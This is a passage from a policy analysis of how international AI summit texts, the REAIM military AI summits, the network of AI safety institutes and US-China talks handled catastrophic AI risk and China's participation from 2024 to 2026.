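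The OECD's account of the session ends with a list of open questions, including how to measure risk, how to build consensus and what should happen when a model crosses a threshold. The OECD wrote that the discussions, held nearly nine months after the ministers' promise, "started this urgent process". After the summit, an opinion writer in the Deccan Herald regretted that governments had not set clearer thresholds. In August 2025, Schuett and colleagues wrote that it "remains unclear what specific thresholds would be appropriate".

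There is no sign that the 27 governments and the EU made a joint proposal, and they agreed on no thresholds. On a generous reading, they still kept their promise, because they had stated only an "ambition" to develop proposals "for consideration", and people did consider the subject. As for depth, the pledge produced a survey, a consultation and a panel, though the OECD might have done some of this anyway.

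Part of the explanation is that the task was hard, but governments could have agreed on a provisional threshold and revised it later. Some participants at the Paris session pointed out that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

The deadline also depended on France, which was hosting the next summit and planned to make safety only one of five topics, according to French officials cited in CSIS's article on Seoul. The ministers had therefore tied their most specific promise to a meeting with a broader agenda. They had not arranged for anyone to report on progress, which was the only one of the five marks their statement missed, so no government had to explain in Paris why there was nothing to discuss.

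China never endorsed the promise, so it cannot have caused this failure by weakening it. The governments that wrote the promise, including the United States, Britain and most of their closest allies, let it lapse. This counts against the idea that a forum will act on the specific texts it writes without China.

The comparison also shows that specific wording is a poor predictor of what governments will do. Bletchley's testing statement was vaguer about the dangers than Seoul's, but Britain's institute went on to test advanced models. It may have done so regardless, because Britain had already launched the institute when it published the statement. The ministers in Seoul promised something nobody was already doing, so their statement would have been deeper if they had carried it out.

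Companies had set most of the thresholds that existed by the time of the Paris summit. Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic had published safety frameworks that set out when the risks from their models would be unacceptable. Participants at the OECD session noticed that companies' frameworks often covered the same dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems acting autonomously. These dangers overlap with the capabilities that ministers described in Seoul. But each company chose its own limits and could change them without asking any government.

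## Why do the Paris and New Delhi texts say so little about catastrophic risk?

At the Seoul summit, 27 governments and the EU hoped to have proposals for severe-risk thresholds ready by the Paris summit of February 2025. The Paris statement does not mention thresholds, and the New Delhi Declaration, issued a year later, does not contain the word "risk". The drafts and reports from the summits support three explanations better than they support a Chinese objection: the hosts of both summits chose other subjects, many more countries took part, and a new US administration preferred to talk about opportunity instead of safety. Critics of inviting China had predicted texts much like these, and China endorsed both.

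### The Paris statement

The French president's office, the Élysée, published the final text, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), on the second day of the Paris summit. The fifth of its six numbered paragraphs is about safety and is three sentences long. The governments "commend the role" of the Bletchley and Seoul summits, note the voluntary commitments made there, and promise to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity", which roughly means disinformation. They use the word "risk" for nothing else, and the words "frontier" and "catastrophic" do not appear.

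The statement has none of the five marks of specificity. Its definite plans, such as an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use and a network of observatories on jobs, have nothing to do with the safety of advanced AI. It also lists conferences at which governments will "follow up on our commitments", but no safety work is due at any of them.

The range of first-day signatories suggests that signing the Paris text committed them to little. They included 57 countries (Cambodia joined later), UNESCO, the university Sciences Po and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, called the failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*.

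### Why Britain and the United States refused

Britain said it had refused to sign because the statement was too weak. In a letter to another peer, the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) wrote that the government "agreed with much" of the statement, but that it "did not provide enough practical clarity on global governance" or sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Britain did sign separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

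This may not be the whole explanation. PYMNTS reports that a British government source complained about specific language that Britain could not get changed, but it does not report what the language was. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who found it hard to tell what the government disagreed with. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington, saying "This isn't about the US."

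Britain's later behaviour gives some reason to doubt that denial. In New Delhi it endorsed a text that mentions neither governance nor national security, which it would have refused by the standard it applied in Paris. This time the United States endorsed the text too. The British government may have changed its mind about what a summit text is for, but a wish to stay close to Washington probably played some part in its decision in Paris, though no official account confirms this.

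The United States gave no official reason for refusing to sign the Paris statement. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and he criticised European laws in particular. The statement imposed no regulation, so his speech does not fully explain the refusal. CSIS reports that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Heise online's *AI summit in Paris* cites a Politico report that the obstacle was wording about "sustainable" and "inclusive" AI. None of the reported objections concerned China's endorsement or catastrophic risk, which the text did not mention.

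Max Tegmark, the MIT researcher who opposes a race to AGI, said the Paris statement's "weakness led countries not to sign" (Davies 2025, *'Devoid of any meaning'*). That matches Britain's explanation for not signing, but not the United States'. More detail on global governance would have addressed one of Britain's stated complaints but given the United States another reason not to sign.

France kept wording in the Paris statement that it had good reason to think the United States would reject, and published the text without American support. The statement was therefore not quite reduced to what every country would accept. China's 2025 endorsement shows that China could accept the text, but it doesn't show that France cut anything to get that endorsement.

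### The New Delhi Declaration

Governments agreed to do even less in New Delhi. In the final version of the text, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026), they "take note" of six voluntary initiatives on subjects such as access to computing resources and retraining workers. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. "Security" appears twice, in a short passage on "Secure and Trusted AI" that recognises its importance but describes no threat. "Safety" does not appear. Like the Paris statement, the Declaration meets none of the five marks.

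The wording was already this weak before the summit. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), the draft circulated to EU delegations on 10 February, uses "safety", "security" and "voluntary" exactly as often as the final New Delhi text, so "safety" had been left out by then. The Council described the draft as "revised", which means there was at least one earlier version, but no earlier version is public to show what changed.

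India had used the word "safety" while preparing for the summit. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection from the Indian branch of the Carnegie Endowment, note that one of the summit's working groups was called "Safe and Trusted AI". The group proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared set of resources for testing and evaluating AI systems. The Declaration instead has a "Trusted AI Commons", which appears to be the same project under another name. Singh and colleagues say that India did not push for "safety" in the Declaration, but they do not say whether anyone asked for the word to be removed.

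The United States may be why the two texts say so little about catastrophic risk. In June 2025 it removed "safety" from the name of its AI institute, as Britain had done a few months earlier. It also stayed out of the Trusted AI Commons, which 22 countries, including Britain, France and Japan, had endorsed by February 2026, according to CPPR's *India AI Summit*. China moved the other way, at least in its choice of English names, when it launched its counterpart to the Western institutes at the Paris summit as the China AI Safety and Development Association.

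On 20 February the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He said that a policy focus on "safety and speculative risks" protects established companies and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy (Kratsios 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He also warned governments against joining international efforts that were "purely symbolic". The next day India published the Declaration, with the United States among its endorsers.

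*Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank Brookings, points to the references to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks and suggests that the administration may accept soft cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies. That can be only part of the answer, since the Paris statement was not binding either. The difference in vocabulary is more telling. The Paris statement uses the words "inclusive", "sustainable", "diversity" and "governance", none of which appears in the New Delhi Declaration. The Paris text also reaffirmed a commitment to a UN dialogue on AI governance, which the New Delhi text omits. Kratsios accused that dialogue of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear".

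India may have removed these subjects because Washington asked it to, because it expected Washington to reject them, or simply because it wanted a text about development. But American preferences explain the pattern of omissions better than Chinese ones do, because Beijing had accepted all of the omitted language in Paris.

Singh and colleagues credit India with balancing very different approaches to AI and winning the Declaration the broadest support of any summit text. But Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, called it "another round of generic voluntary promises". She told AFP that American support showed the agenda was "AI-industry approved, not one that meaningfully protects the public" (Free Malaysia Today, 2026). Both views are consistent with a text that contained almost nothing for governments to object to.

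India's official count of endorsers rose from 88 on 21 February to 91 on 24 February, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Singh and colleagues count 92 countries plus two organisations, but the foreign ministry's later list has only 92 entries in all, so they seem to have counted the organisations twice.

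### How the hosts changed the subject

France had decided well before its summit that safety would not be the main theme, and it replaced "Safety" with "Action" in the name. Anne Bouverot, the French envoy in charge, dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them, according to *Leaked*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer. President Emmanuel Macron wanted the summit to attract investment, and CSIS reports that France announced commitments of more than €109 billion.

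Transformer also published a draft of the Paris statement dated 30 January 2025, twelve days before the summit ended. Its paragraph on safety is identical to the final one. The version that the Council of the EU (2025) sent to delegations on 7 February has the same paragraph, though it differs from the other two in one sentence about AI governance. The three versions contain no sign that anyone was still arguing over catastrophic risk by the end of January.

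The dates also make it unlikely that the change of US administration explains the Paris text, since President Donald Trump had been in office for only ten days when the leaked draft was written. If France had left out catastrophic risk to please him, it would presumably have cut "gender equality", "linguistic diversity" and the many uses of "sustainable" as well. France kept those words even after Transformer predicted from the draft that the Americans would probably refuse to sign.

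India likewise chose "impact" as its theme and focused on using AI in fields such as farming, health care and education. At the summit, thirteen companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, voluntarily committed to publish anonymised findings about how people use their systems and to improve testing in under-represented languages. In Seoul, companies had promised to set limits on risk and not to release models that exceeded them. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, an analysis by the AI policy think tank IAPS, calls the New Delhi commitments "fairly mild" by comparison.

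These company promises are useful evidence because they did not need Beijing's agreement, yet severe risk disappeared from them just as it did from the governments' text. The host's agenda could explain both omissions, and so could the companies' own interests, since a promise to publish usage data restricts them less than a promise to withhold a product. *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues, 2026) describes every summit in the series as a "complex tussle" between the host country's aims and the AI industry. This is plausible, but the paper does not identify any sentence that a company had removed.

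### Did the larger number of countries matter?

Jessica Galissaire, of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, told Davies that when this many countries draft a text together, looking for the "smallest common denominator" often produces "a very weak statement, or even platitudes". CSIS made a similar point about Paris.

By Underdal's reasoning, however, adding countries weakens a text only if one of them is less willing to accept strong language than every existing participant. Neither Galissaire nor CSIS names a country that objected to stronger language on catastrophic risk. India and Indonesia, which might seem likely to object, had accepted the Seoul text's detailed passages on weapons and human oversight.

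The number of participating countries probably had a less direct effect. Most of the countries that joined in Paris and New Delhi have no company building frontier models, and many worry more about being left without AI than about losing control of it. The Paris statement therefore gives a good deal of space to the digital divide and helping developing countries. Because officials have limited time to negotiate and leaders want a short text, these subjects leave less room for precise language about danger, though a host can include both.

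A host that measures success by the number of endorsements also has a reason to avoid anything that might lose it one. India delayed publishing the Declaration by a day to collect more endorsements, although the wording was already settled.

### What is known about China's part

In Paris, Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing said China was willing to work with other countries on AI security, according to PYMNTS. China's delegation to New Delhi was smaller and made fewer announcements, perhaps because the summit coincided with the Chinese New Year. *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026) describes China as "all but absent". IAPS reports that China's representative, vice-minister Chen Jiachang, called for deeper cooperation on global AI governance. The United States was the party in New Delhi least willing to engage in such cooperation.

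A few phrases in the texts suit Beijing. The Paris statement lists Shanghai's annual World AI Conference among the next milestones. The New Delhi Declaration praises open-source AI and promises respect for "national sovereignty". But other governments like these things too. France made open models one of the Paris summit's principles, and Kratsios praised both American open-source models and "national self-determination". None of the phrases removes a promise about catastrophic risk.

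There is no published account of what Chinese negotiators asked for during the drafting of either text. A small delegation at the summit is little evidence either way, because officials had settled most of the wording beforehand. Beijing may have objected to language on catastrophic risk in an early draft, or it may not have needed to, if the hosts never proposed any.

### What a comparison with Bletchley can prove

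China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "catastrophic" harm, and the later Paris and New Delhi texts, which did not. The table shows the main differences among the three texts, with counts of references to AI safety from Singh and colleagues.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host's theme | Safety | Action | Impact |
| Endorsing countries | 28 at first | 58 | 90 |
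| China | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| United States | Endorsed, under Biden | Refused, under Trump | Endorsed, under Trump |
| References to AI safety | 15 | 6 | 0 |
| Names catastrophic harm | Yes | No | No |
| Other marks met | Barely one | None | None |

Since China endorsed all three, its presence alone cannot explain why only one of them mentions catastrophe.

China could still have had an effect. Beijing might have weakened all three texts, with Bletchley ending up stronger only because Britain started from a stronger draft. China's position could also have hardened after 2023. The host's theme and the number of countries changed together, so their effects can't be separated with only three summits. The leaked Paris draft is more useful than the table because it makes it unlikely that pressure from the new US administration explains the Paris text.

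Paris and New Delhi are also poor tests of what China would accept. A host would have to propose a passage on biological weapons or loss of control, and be prepared to publish it without China's endorsement, to find out whether Beijing would block it. None of the public drafts contains such a passage. In New Delhi, leaving China out would not have been enough to produce one either. The text would still have needed the approval of the American government, which had just criticised the whole subject from the summit stage. Otherwise India would have had to go without the US signature, which it had already failed to get as co-chair in Paris.

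## What happened when the military AI summits asked rivals for more?

A separate series of summits on military AI is a better test of what China will refuse to endorse than the Paris or New Delhi summits. The organisers invited both the United States and China and asked more of governments each time. Both countries endorsed the first text, only the United States endorsed the second, and neither endorsed the third.

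The Netherlands and South Korea began the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits in 2023. The summits cover all military uses of AI, including weapons and software that advises commanders. Like the texts from the AI safety summits, REAIM texts are not legally binding, and governments can endorse them after the summit.

| Summit | States present | Endorsers | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
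| The Hague, February 2023 | 80 | 57 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | More than 90 | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 85 | 35 on the day, 45 later | No | No |

The endorser totals, except the 35, come from the host governments. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) lists 57 endorsers, although Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence* put the number above 60. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) gives 61 for Seoul, and Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 but gives no attendance figure. The attendance figure of 85 and the count of 35 endorsers come from a Reuters report, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026). That report also wrongly says China stayed out in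 2023, when China is on the Dutch list.

### How the texts changed

In The Hague, governments mostly agreed that they needed to understand military AI better. In REAIM's Call to Action (2023), they admitted that they could not foresee all the technology's consequences, and they invited states to develop "national frameworks, strategies and principles" without specifying what these should contain. The following month, Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* called the text "relatively unspecific regarding concrete measures".

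The Seoul text, REAIM's Blueprint for Action (2024), covered much more dangerous uses. Governments stressed the need to stop AI from helping states or terrorists acquire weapons of mass destruction. They also called it "especially crucial" to maintain "human control and involvement" in every action critical to a decision about using nuclear weapons.

These clauses commit governments to less than their subject suggests. The Blueprint invites states to "affirm", "recognize" and "stress" points, so its endorsers stressed the importance of human control over nuclear weapons but did not promise to maintain it. On testing and national oversight, they committed only to further discussions.

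In A Coruña, governments turned to what defence ministries should do day to day. The table compares REAIM's Pathways to Action (2026) with the two earlier texts.

| Subject | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of nuclear weapons | Nothing | "human control and involvement" | Nothing |
| Role of humans | "responsible and accountable for decisions" | also "judgement and control over the use of force" | AI should "support, not replace" human judgement |
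| Legal reviews of weapons | Nothing | "encourage the development" of procedures | "conduct legal reviews" |
| Records | Nothing | Efforts on traceability "need to continue" | "maintain audit trails", with incident reporting |
| Official in charge | Nothing | Nothing | A national focal point, such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer" |

The 2026 text is the most specific of the three about procedure, since an auditor could check whether a ministry keeps audit trails or has appointed the official. But the governments removed any reference to nuclear weapons. They also asked states only to "consider" risk assessments and crisis hotlines, and to share information on their policies only "where consistent with national security". None of the three texts sets a deadline for this work or arranges a review of what each government has done.

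*The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore security institute RSIS, finds the missing nuclear clause unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they use their arsenals. In 2025 they all voted against or abstained on a UN resolution on AI and nuclear weapons. Yet the United States, Britain and France had endorsed the nuclear clause in Seoul in 2024, so their general reluctance does not explain why it was missing in 2026. The drafting history is not public.

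### What the United States wrote without China

During the first REAIM summit, the US State Department presented the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US had drafted outside the summit series. The first version said states should "maintain human control and involvement" in nuclear decisions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*.

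The United States dropped that sentence from the final version, which it released in November 2023 with a first group of endorsers that did not include China or Russia. CNAS (2024), a think tank, urged Washington to "push for consensus" on the deleted nuclear norms, which suggests that some of the countries Washington wanted as endorsers had not accepted them. Ten months after the release, governments adopted almost exactly the deleted wording at the Seoul summit, which China attended.

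On other subjects, the Declaration was more specific than the Call to Action. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) reproduces the Declaration's ten measures with a commentary. For example, senior officials should oversee "high-consequence applications", a state's own defence staff should be able to audit how developers built a system, and militaries should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

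The endorsers said they "will" implement the measures and release "appropriate information" about how they are doing so. This comes closer to a check on progress than anything in the three REAIM texts, though each government decides what information is appropriate.

The Declaration probably required little change from the United States. Steene, a Pentagon adviser who helped develop it, and Jenks trace several of its measures to existing American policy. A Pentagon directive already required senior officials to review most autonomous weapons, and the measure on unintended bias came from the Pentagon's ethical principles. The bias measure also closely resembled a principle that NATO adopted in 2021, so countries outside NATO may have had more to change.

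By March 2024, 54 states had endorsed the Declaration, according to Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). They met that month and planned three working groups. The much vaguer Call to Action had only slightly more endorsers, so more specific wording does not always shrink a group by much.

China did not join. Wang reported in the South China Morning Post that analysts thought Beijing was more interested in multilateral discussions than in limiting its military options. But Beijing may also have been unwilling to endorse any military text that Washington had written, however vague.

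### Who held back, and why

Beijing has not explained its decision in Seoul. When a Chinese broadcaster asked about the summit the next day, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning listed China's principles, including "a prudent and responsible attitude" and upholding multilateralism. The ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024*, does not mention the Blueprint.

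Summit remarks by Ma Shengkun, the head of the Chinese delegation, overlap with the Blueprint. He encouraged all countries to strengthen risk assessment and train their personnel, according to Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024). He also wanted major powers to respect other countries' security concerns and avoid an arms race, which the Blueprint lists among the risks.

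Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Fox News (2024) that China is wary of any agreement "in which it has not been the architect" and sees such efforts as attempts to limit its military use of AI. His first point fits China's advice at The Hague to work through the United Nations. But China endorsed the Call to Action, though it had not been the architect of that agreement either.

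The nuclear clause is an obvious candidate for what changed. According to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*, the White House said before the Seoul summit that China had refused to make a commitment on the subject. Two months after the summit, however, the American and Chinese presidents agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons (RSIS, 2025). Beijing may have changed its mind by then, or it may have preferred to make this promise directly to Washington in return for the same promise.

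Lee reports in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out* that China was one of about 30 states that sent representatives to Seoul but did not endorse the text. India, Brazil, South Africa and Austria had attended the first summit, in The Hague, without endorsing its Call to Action, the vaguest of the summit texts. Just Security counts Brazil, South Africa and Austria among the states that want to ban lethal autonomous weapons, and the Stop Killer Robots campaign called the commitments made in The Hague weak. Vague wording may have been a reason for governments that want a ban not to endorse the Call to Action. Austria later endorsed the more detailed A Coruña text.

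In A Coruña, several delegates told Waldersee that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions American threats to annex Greenland and disputes over Ukraine and the regulation of technology companies. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable with "more concrete policies", which is closer to the critics' argument.

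Waldersee quotes no American official on why the United States held back. Donald Trump's administration probably objected more to joining such a text than to any particular clause. Under Joe Biden three years earlier, the United States had put much of the same content into its own Declaration, including legal reviews, rigorous testing, auditable records and training. Two weeks after A Coruña, the head of the American delegation in New Delhi rejected "global governance of AI" altogether.

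Many smaller countries also dropped out. Of the 57 states that endorsed the Call to Action, 24 are missing from Spain's list, including Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, NATO members that border Russia and rely heavily on American protection. These four may have held back because the United States did, though they have not said so. Some of the 24 may not have attended. Twelve countries on Spain's list had not endorsed the Call to Action, among them Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons.

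### Did more specific wording drive the rivals away?

The change from The Hague to Seoul fits the critics' claim that rivals don't endorse more specific texts. The wording became more specific and China stopped endorsing it, while the United States and most other governments continued to. China had also stayed out of the civilian Seoul Ministerial Statement in May 2024, after endorsing the vaguer Bletchley Declaration. Two such refusals in one year are stronger evidence for the claim than one would be, though the reasons for both are unknown.

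Specific wording explains the outcome at A Coruña less well. The governments dropped the clause on nuclear weapons, the most sensitive one in the Seoul text, but China still did not return. The United States left even though it had already recommended the added procedures to others. If specific wording were the main cause, the United States should have been one of the easiest governments to keep.

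China is therefore not the only rival that leaves, and a host that excluded it might still lose other participants. The first two summits provide no evidence of whether Russia would have stayed or left, because the organisers did not invite it.

At the military summits, South Korea published a stronger text without China's endorsement, and Spain published its text without the endorsement of either China or the United States. This also differs from what critics of China's invitation to Bletchley feared, which was that a reluctant China would weaken the wording for everyone. The summits lost members instead, which is closer to Barrett's account of demanding treaties than to Underdal's law of the least ambitious program. Reluctant governments may also have weakened the drafts before publication, and the missing dates and reviews would be consistent with that.

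Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, accepted this trade-off in Seoul, telling Reuters, "We will never have the whole world on board." Giacomo Persi Paoli, of the UN's disarmament research institute, warned in the same report that "going too fast, too soon" could put many countries off. Three weeks after the A Coruña summit, RSIS found no sign of whether there would be a fourth. It suggested that any future meeting focus on applying the existing principles instead of negotiating another text.

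### How much carries over to AI safety

Three summits allow only two comparisons, and the second is hard to interpret because of the change of government in Washington and the quarrel between the United States and Europe. The A Coruña meeting also took place later than planned, and RSIS thinks governments had lost some momentum by then.

Military AI is also more sensitive than most of what the AI safety summits discuss. Brekelmans told Waldersee that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible limits, but each fears that limiting itself will give its adversaries an advantage. A government that slows down its own weapons may lose a war, but it gives up little by agreeing to test whether a chatbot can help a terrorist, since it doesn't want the terrorist to succeed. China could therefore refuse the military texts and still accept equally specific ones about terrorists'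 use of biological weapons.

The difference is smaller for loss of control. A government that holds back a powerful model because it might escape human control also gives up some of the military and economic advantage the model could have brought. Washington and Beijing may therefore behave on this subject much as they did at the military summits.

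## Have smaller groups gone further than the summits?

Governments that wanted more than a summit statement could meet in smaller groups. Since 2024, nine countries and the EU have tested AI models together without China, and the US and China have held bilateral talks. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom expected cooperation to go deeper in groups that start with the states most willing to cooperate, a description that fits the testing group much better than it fits the US and China. The testing group has done joint technical work that no summit statement required, but it places no limits on developers. The US and China agreed in September 2026 to warn each other about AI incidents but have not yet explained how they will do it.

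### Ten members test the same models

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the United States as host and first chair. The other members are the UK, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore (UK AISI, 2026). Nearly the same group agreed to the Bletchley testing statement, but the network adds Kenya, and Germany and Italy have no seats separate from the EU's.

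The annex to the Seoul Declaration said only that governments "may" run joint tests, but six months later they did so.

China had no comparable institute when the network began, and launched one only in February 2025. The members would probably have excluded China anyway, because joint tests of whether a model can help with weapons or hacking would reveal the model's abilities and the testers' methods to a rival government.

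The network has run three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first as a pilot for the San Francisco meeting. They tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on general academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts that were not in the document it was supposed to use. None of this measured a catastrophic risk. The institutes wanted to learn how testers in different countries could examine the same model in comparable ways.

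Singapore's institute led the second, much larger test in February 2025. The participants tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Human reviewers and another language model both graded the answers. The safeguards and the automated grader were both more reliable in some languages than in others. The grader's reliability matters because few institutes have enough staff to read thousands of answers in ten languages.

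The third test, later in 2025, moved on to agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves using tools such as a web browser. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cyberattacks. The institutes focused more on how to run such tests than on how the models scored, because methods for testing agents were still new.

This work is dull, but a threshold for severe risk would depend on it. Suppose governments had agreed in Paris that nobody should release a model that can help a novice make a nerve agent. If British testers found that a model could do this and Japanese testers found that it could not, the agreement would apply differently in the two countries, and the developer could quote whichever result it preferred.

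### The network drops the word "safety"

In December 2025 CAISI, the American member, hosted the network in San Diego alongside a machine-learning conference. The members then renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name omits "safety", as MLex noted in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and announces that Britain will become the network's coordinator.

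Neither explanation includes American politics. But the United States and Britain had both already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes, so the Trump administration may not have had to apply much pressure.

The new name also describes a narrower job. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* says the network has refocused on the science behind evaluation. In July 2026 the network published a best-practice guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, on how to define an evaluation's objectives and choose suitable tests. Such a guide helps an institute measure what a model can do, but it does not set a level at which the model would be too dangerous to release.

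American policy seems to have limited the network in a more practical way too. The network's reports on the second and third tests name participants from all nine other members but not from the United States, where most of the leading developers are. The Americans took part in San Diego, and CAISI wrote in February 2026 that the preliminary consensus there reflected many of its own efforts and that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. The network may have survived a change of government in Washington because the new administration regards it as a way to spread American testing methods.

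### How deep is the network's work?

The network has done better than the summits at producing finished work. Named institutes took on particular tasks and completed them, while the 27 governments that promised in Seoul to make proposals on thresholds never made any.

The network's depth is harder to judge. Britain and Singapore would probably have developed their own tests without it, so it mainly got members to run the same tests, compare the results and write down what they had learned. This was a real change in behaviour, but it didn't require any member to restrict a company or delay a model.

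The network's record also doesn't show that most of this work required leaving China out. The first two tests used models that anyone can download, and an expert in Beijing could have checked the Mandarin prompts without learning any American secrets. The security objection to including China is much stronger for the tests on cyberattacks. It would be stronger still if the institutes began jointly testing whether unreleased models can help with biological weapons, the kind of work that would best justify a closed group.

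Critics of China's participation in the summits hoped that democracies would agree on more among themselves. The democracies in the network had two years to do so without Chinese officials present, and they chose to work on measurement. Some of them may have wanted limits on dangerous models, but the United States did not, and the others could hardly set effective limits on American developers without it. Underdal's law also applies among friendly states. The network started with willing members, but the United States became reluctant when its government changed, and the others could not easily do without it.

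### China's own forums

China has meanwhile put its effort into forums with far more members. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, co-sponsored by more than 140 countries, on helping developing countries build AI capacity. A year later Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wanted to base in Shanghai.

Shanghai also hosts the annual World AI Conference, where China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July 2026, most of them in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). Chinese state media and commentators claimed that this success had frightened Washington into asking for talks. They offered no evidence, and the United States had its own reasons to want talks after a summer of AI incidents.

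Exclusion from the testing network was probably not why China built these forums. Beijing called for a UN body on AI and criticised "exclusive groups" in October 2023, before the network existed and just after Britain had invited China to Bletchley. American chip controls had by then given it a much stronger grievance than being left out of a group of testing institutes.

The two sorts of forum also serve different needs. Most of China's partners have no frontier model to test. They want computing power, trained people and access to models, and the network offers little of that. China would therefore probably have courted these countries even if it had been a member of the network. Its exclusion gave Beijing a useful argument to other governments, that the West had shut them out too, but this was at most a contributing cause of China's outreach.

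Excluding China may cause problems later. If China's partners adopt Chinese methods for testing models, two sets of standards could develop, and governments using one would learn little from test results produced under the other. There is little sign of this yet, because China's forums have dealt more with access and development than with dangerous capabilities.

### From Geneva to Lima

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The Chinese foreign ministry sent officials from its department for North America and Oceania.

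Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, a newsletter article on Chinese technology policy, infers from the choice of officials that the two sides wanted different things. China gave its technology ministries only a supporting role, and seems to have treated AI as one more topic that could steady the relationship, as climate talks once had. The Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risks. A meeting can help steady the relationship just by taking place, but managing risks requires results.

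The Geneva talks produced no agreement. That August, Jake Sullivan, the American national security adviser, met Wang Yi, China's top diplomat. The Chinese account of the meeting indicated that there would be a second round, as Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* noted at the time, but none took place under President Joe Biden.

In November 2024, however, Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society, writing before the agreements of autumn 2026, called this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two governments had reached. The United States had already made this promise, but two months earlier China had declined to endorse the Seoul summit's text on military AI, which contained a similar clause.

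The Lima agreement is therefore the best evidence that two rivals can agree bilaterally on something that one of them will not accept in a larger forum. It is still weak evidence of depth, because China may never have planned to let software decide on a nuclear strike, and neither government offered the other a way to verify its commitment.

The Geneva channel then disappeared when Donald Trump took office, as did the State Department post whose holder had helped lead it. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian (2026) of Tsinghua University in Beijing found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks on the subject. Xiao was writing in early September 2026, when the talks were about to resume.

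### The agreement of September 2026

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to restart government talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). On 20 September, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed that each government tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Bessent presented the idea as a line of communication, well short of a treaty.

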